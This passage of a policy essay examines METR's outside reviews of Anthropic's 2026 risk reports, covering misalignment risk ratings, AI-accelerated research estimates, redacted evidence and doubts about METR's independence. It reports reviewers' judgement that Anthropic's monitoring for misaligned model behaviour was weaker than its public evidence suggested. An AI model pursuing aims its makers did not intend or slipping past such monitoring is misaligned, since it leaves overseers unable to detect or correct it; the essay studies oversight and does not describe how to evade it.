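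Neither side fully answers who supplies the evidence. An agency that asks only for evidence will hear most from those who can afford to produce it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, describes the risk of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of their submissions. It distinguishes issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice to the policy they favour, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens the range of options.

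### What METR's reviews could settle

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to an outside audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers February to July. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

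Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

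METR's review settled some questions that the public could not have settled alone. METR read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and some details of method.

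But METR worked only from Anthropic's own report, in what it called a relatively lightweight review. It could test the reasoning and look for gaps, but it could not uncover evidence Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Its main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve. The verdict applies only to Anthropic's models as of July 2026, and more capable models will need a new assessment.

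METR had reached a similar split judgement in May on an earlier report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the claim, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original case alone. It found that the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A summary that reports only METR's agreement would leave out these criticisms.

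Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic estimated in its public report that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

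In October, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The public can't check much of the basis for this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors go faster, which may be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

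Critics doubt that METR can be a check on Anthropic. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) points out that METR has about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it accepts free use of the companies' models for research. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. The ties are a fair worry, but METR's reviews sharply criticised the company's evidence, which a captured reviewer would have had reason to avoid. METR's lack of legal authority is the harder problem. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their published analysis of risk, according to Akinai's Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (2026). Other developers have no duty to allow similar access.

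A government could give evaluators that authority by law and let a public body examine evidence that must stay secret. It would still need to publish as many of the underlying figures as possible. In 1996 a GAO report included both the Pentagon's test results and the estimate of 250,000 attacks, and within weeks a reader with no special access worked out that the estimate was about three times too high. Outsiders cannot yet check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate in this way.
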